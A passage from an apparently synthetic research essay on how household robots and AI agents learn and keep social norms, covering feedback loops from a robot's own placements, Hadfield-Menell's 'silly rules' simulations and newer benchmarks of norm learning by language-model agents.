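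The family left the mug where the robot put it, which is some evidence that they don't mind. If people who minded had a one-in-ten chance of moving it back each evening, there would be only a 6% chance of 27 evenings without a correction. But this figure holds only if they decide afresh each evening. Someone who decided in the first week that correcting the robot wasn't worth the trouble would leave the mug there every evening after that. Even if nobody minds, the robot has learned only that the left shelf is acceptable.

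Snapshot inference is open to the same mistake, because the family didn't arrange everything in the room. Side-effect penalties could make the error harder to undo. Lindner and colleagues note that these penalties are based on the assumption that people have already arranged the environment to suit themselves. A robot that restarts each morning and takes the current room as its baseline would preserve its own mistakes from the day before.

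Tests with fixed records can't detect this, and even tests with simulated residents who respond to the robot, like Patel and Chernova's, can't show how quickly a real home would drift this way. The problem should be worse for robots that act too readily. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested AI agents controlling robots and connected devices in simulated homes. The agents generally intervened wrongly more often than they missed a needed intervention, although one model often failed to act when it should have.

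The family may change too. After a month of finding the mug on the left, people may look for it there and start putting it there themselves, and then the robot's rule is no longer wrong. Research on robot vacuum cleaners gives some idea of how homes adjust. *Advancing Household Robotics* (2024) describes a study that followed 30 homes for six months after they got a cleaning robot and identified adaptation as one of four stages in living with it. *Embracing Companion Technologies* (2020) summarises a study of Roomba owners, based on forum posts and 30 interviews, in which people named their vacuums and some described them as valued family members. *Robots in Family Routines* (2024) cites evidence that everyday rituals involving a robot strengthen its place in the owners' routines, which in turn strengthens the rituals.

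This history is only indirect evidence, since a vacuum cleaner doesn't decide where things belong. But it suggests that some owners may put up with a lot from a machine they are fond of, which would make their silence an even less reliable sign of agreement. Trials like the one planned in Wuhan could settle the question if the companies recorded who put each object where.

A robot can also keep a rule going after the family has dropped it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on old examples may perpetuate norms that have only just become obsolete. A robot that counts its own placements as examples would keep adding new ones that support the old rule. If the family stops caring whether the shoes are in a row by the door, but the robot lines them up every night, its records will look as if people still follow the rule perfectly.

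The simplest remedy is for the robot to note who moved each object and leave its own placements out of the count. It would have less data, but all of it would reflect the family's choices. The robot could also leave the mug on the table one evening in five, about six times a month, and see where people put it. The family would have to put the mug away on those evenings, but if five of the six placements were on the right, they would shift the odds by 256 to 1 in the correct direction.

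Even an accurate count won't show whether the family has adopted the robot's rule or puts up with it. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in groups of AI agents, where different states of shared expectation can produce the same behaviour, and concludes that researchers have to make the expectations themselves observable. In a home, the robot could ask whether anyone would rather have the mug somewhere else.

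### Rules that look pointless

A robot that infers rewards from behaviour may also drop a rule because it can't find anything the rule achieves. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue that this could do more damage than it seems. They call a rule important if following it directly benefits somebody else and "silly" if it doesn't, though they stress that silly rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

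One example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke even the feathers, use only dark ones, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. An AI system that learned arrow-making by looking for what helps an arrow fly might leave out most of this. But the ethnographers could tell that these practices were norms, because the one man who made his arrows differently, longer and with bright feathers, was mocked and didn't socialise with the rest of the village.

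Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think silly rules are useful because they show whether a group enforces its rules. In their simulation, each group has 100 members, some of whom punish people who break rules. In every round, the program pairs members up, one as the possible victim and the other as a bystander, and draws a rule at random. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains a point when the bystander is a punisher and loses one otherwise. If it is silly, the victim's score doesn't change, but both members still learn something about how many punishers there are. Punishers lose a small part of their score each round to show that they are willing to punish.

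Members may leave for good at any time. Apart from that small cost, staying pays only if more than half the group are punishers, which each member has to estimate:

estimated share of punishers = α ÷ (α + β)

Here α is the number of punishers the member has seen and β is the number of non-punishers, with a starting value included in each. A member who starts with α = 30 and β = 20 estimates the share of punishers at 60%, as does one who starts with 1.2 and 0.8. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the first member's estimate to 59% and the second's to 40%.

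When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was confident of it, silly rules were only a burden. When they took away 0.02 points a round, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. But when members were unsure of the share of punishers and the loss of points was small, about 75% of the groups in which nine out of ten interactions concerned silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, so that staying was a mistake, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which the researchers also count as a benefit.

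The same formula shows how a robot might affect a household. Suppose a lodger moves in with a family that keeps raw chicken off the bread board and hangs its tea towels with the stripes facing out. The lodger starts with values of 1.2 and 0.8, which give a 60% estimate that someone in the house will enforce a rule. In the first month the towel rule comes up nine times. If people correct a badly hung towel every time, the estimate rises to 93%. If a robot hangs the towels any way round and nobody corrects it, the estimate falls to 11%, and the lodger may be less careful with the chicken. If the robot silently hangs every towel correctly, the lodger sees no breaches or corrections, and the estimate stays at 60%. So even a robot that follows the rule could leave the lodger with less evidence that people enforce rules. Nobody has tested this prediction in a home, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues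 leave open what happens when machines ignore silly rules or enforce them.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, using agents that learned everything by trial and error. The agents gathered berries, including a poisonous type that took effect only 100 steps later. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry marked the agent, and others could earn points by punishing that agent. In other groups, a harmless berry was taboo as well.

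Without any taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. Adding a pointless taboo to the useful one made them better at avoiding it and less likely to relapse into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong. But the groups earned more only in the middle stages of learning, because punishment reduces earnings. The pointless taboo helped by giving agents more practice in punishing, which differs slightly from the mechanism in the original simulation. Both taboos were also part of the game's design, so the experiment doesn't show how a group would come to have them.

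There are good reasons to doubt that this applies to families. A child can't leave for a score of zero when the rules seem weak, and relatives have many other ways to find out whether they can rely on each other. The argument also depends on people treating the enforcement of one rule as evidence about others. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes that much enforcement comes from a very simple reaction, in which people feel good and friendly when behaviour is familiar and bad and less friendly when it isn't. If so, a sharp remark about a tea towel may show only that the towel looked odd, and little about how the family would react to chicken on the bread board.

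Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that when an AI system can't follow every rule, it should give up the "silly" ones first. By their definition, keeping a boiled floor cloth out of the salad basin is silly, because it no longer protects anyone's health. Yet the family might rather lose a vase than use the basin again after the cloth has been in it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems interpret rules by working out what people would agree to. For example, a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles might stop applying once the emergency is over. This works when the purpose of a rule is known, but a system that found no purpose in the basin rule might wrongly conclude that it no longer applied.

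### Copying too much

Recent tests suggest that language models can adopt arbitrary rules. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into a group of AI agents discussing exam questions. The group shared its reasoning only with agents that followed a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol in every message. A newcomer with only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. Adding a component that looked for norms helped, but when some members also had harmless quirks, the newcomer copied the quirks along with the rule.

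The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave some members habits that used up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The newcomers mostly kept copying, ran out of space, and did worse on both the questions and the rule. A robot built this way might hang the tea towels correctly but also leave a cupboard door open because the father always does. Under pressure, it might fail both to tidy and to follow the family's rules.

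Other models seem to need to break a rule before they learn it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as newcomers in simulated cafés, shops and other places governed by one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to use or how to queue. A red cross appeared over anyone who broke the norm. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without breaking it. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0%, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. The best human attempts at each norm averaged 88%, which shows that the tasks were possible but not how well a typical person would do.

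The models learned most from breaking rules themselves, less from seeing other agents break them, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol followed a mistaken rule that it had to keep its distance from agents in other groups. It saw others come close 173 times without penalty, but dropped the rule only after receiving a penalty itself. A household robot that learned this way would have to put the floor cloth in the left basin to discover the rule, and might learn little from seeing a family member told off for the same mistake. People's reactions are also harder to interpret than a red cross.

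Telling the robot the rule, even without a reason, would avoid much of this. *Sabbath Day Home Automation* (2007) describes a Jewish family whose rules forbid switching electrical devices on or off by hand on the Sabbath. Since 1985, the mother, Trisha, had programmed a home automation system to do it for them, including the fish tank light. The system followed the rule without any model of its purpose.

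If nobody has mentioned a rule, a robot could judge how much it matters by how strongly people react when someone breaks it, not by how useful it seems, and ask before dropping it. The robot might also leave some corrections to the family. If a lodger hangs a tea towel the wrong way round, the robot could leave it for someone to notice, because the lodger will learn more from that person's reaction than from finding the towel already turned.
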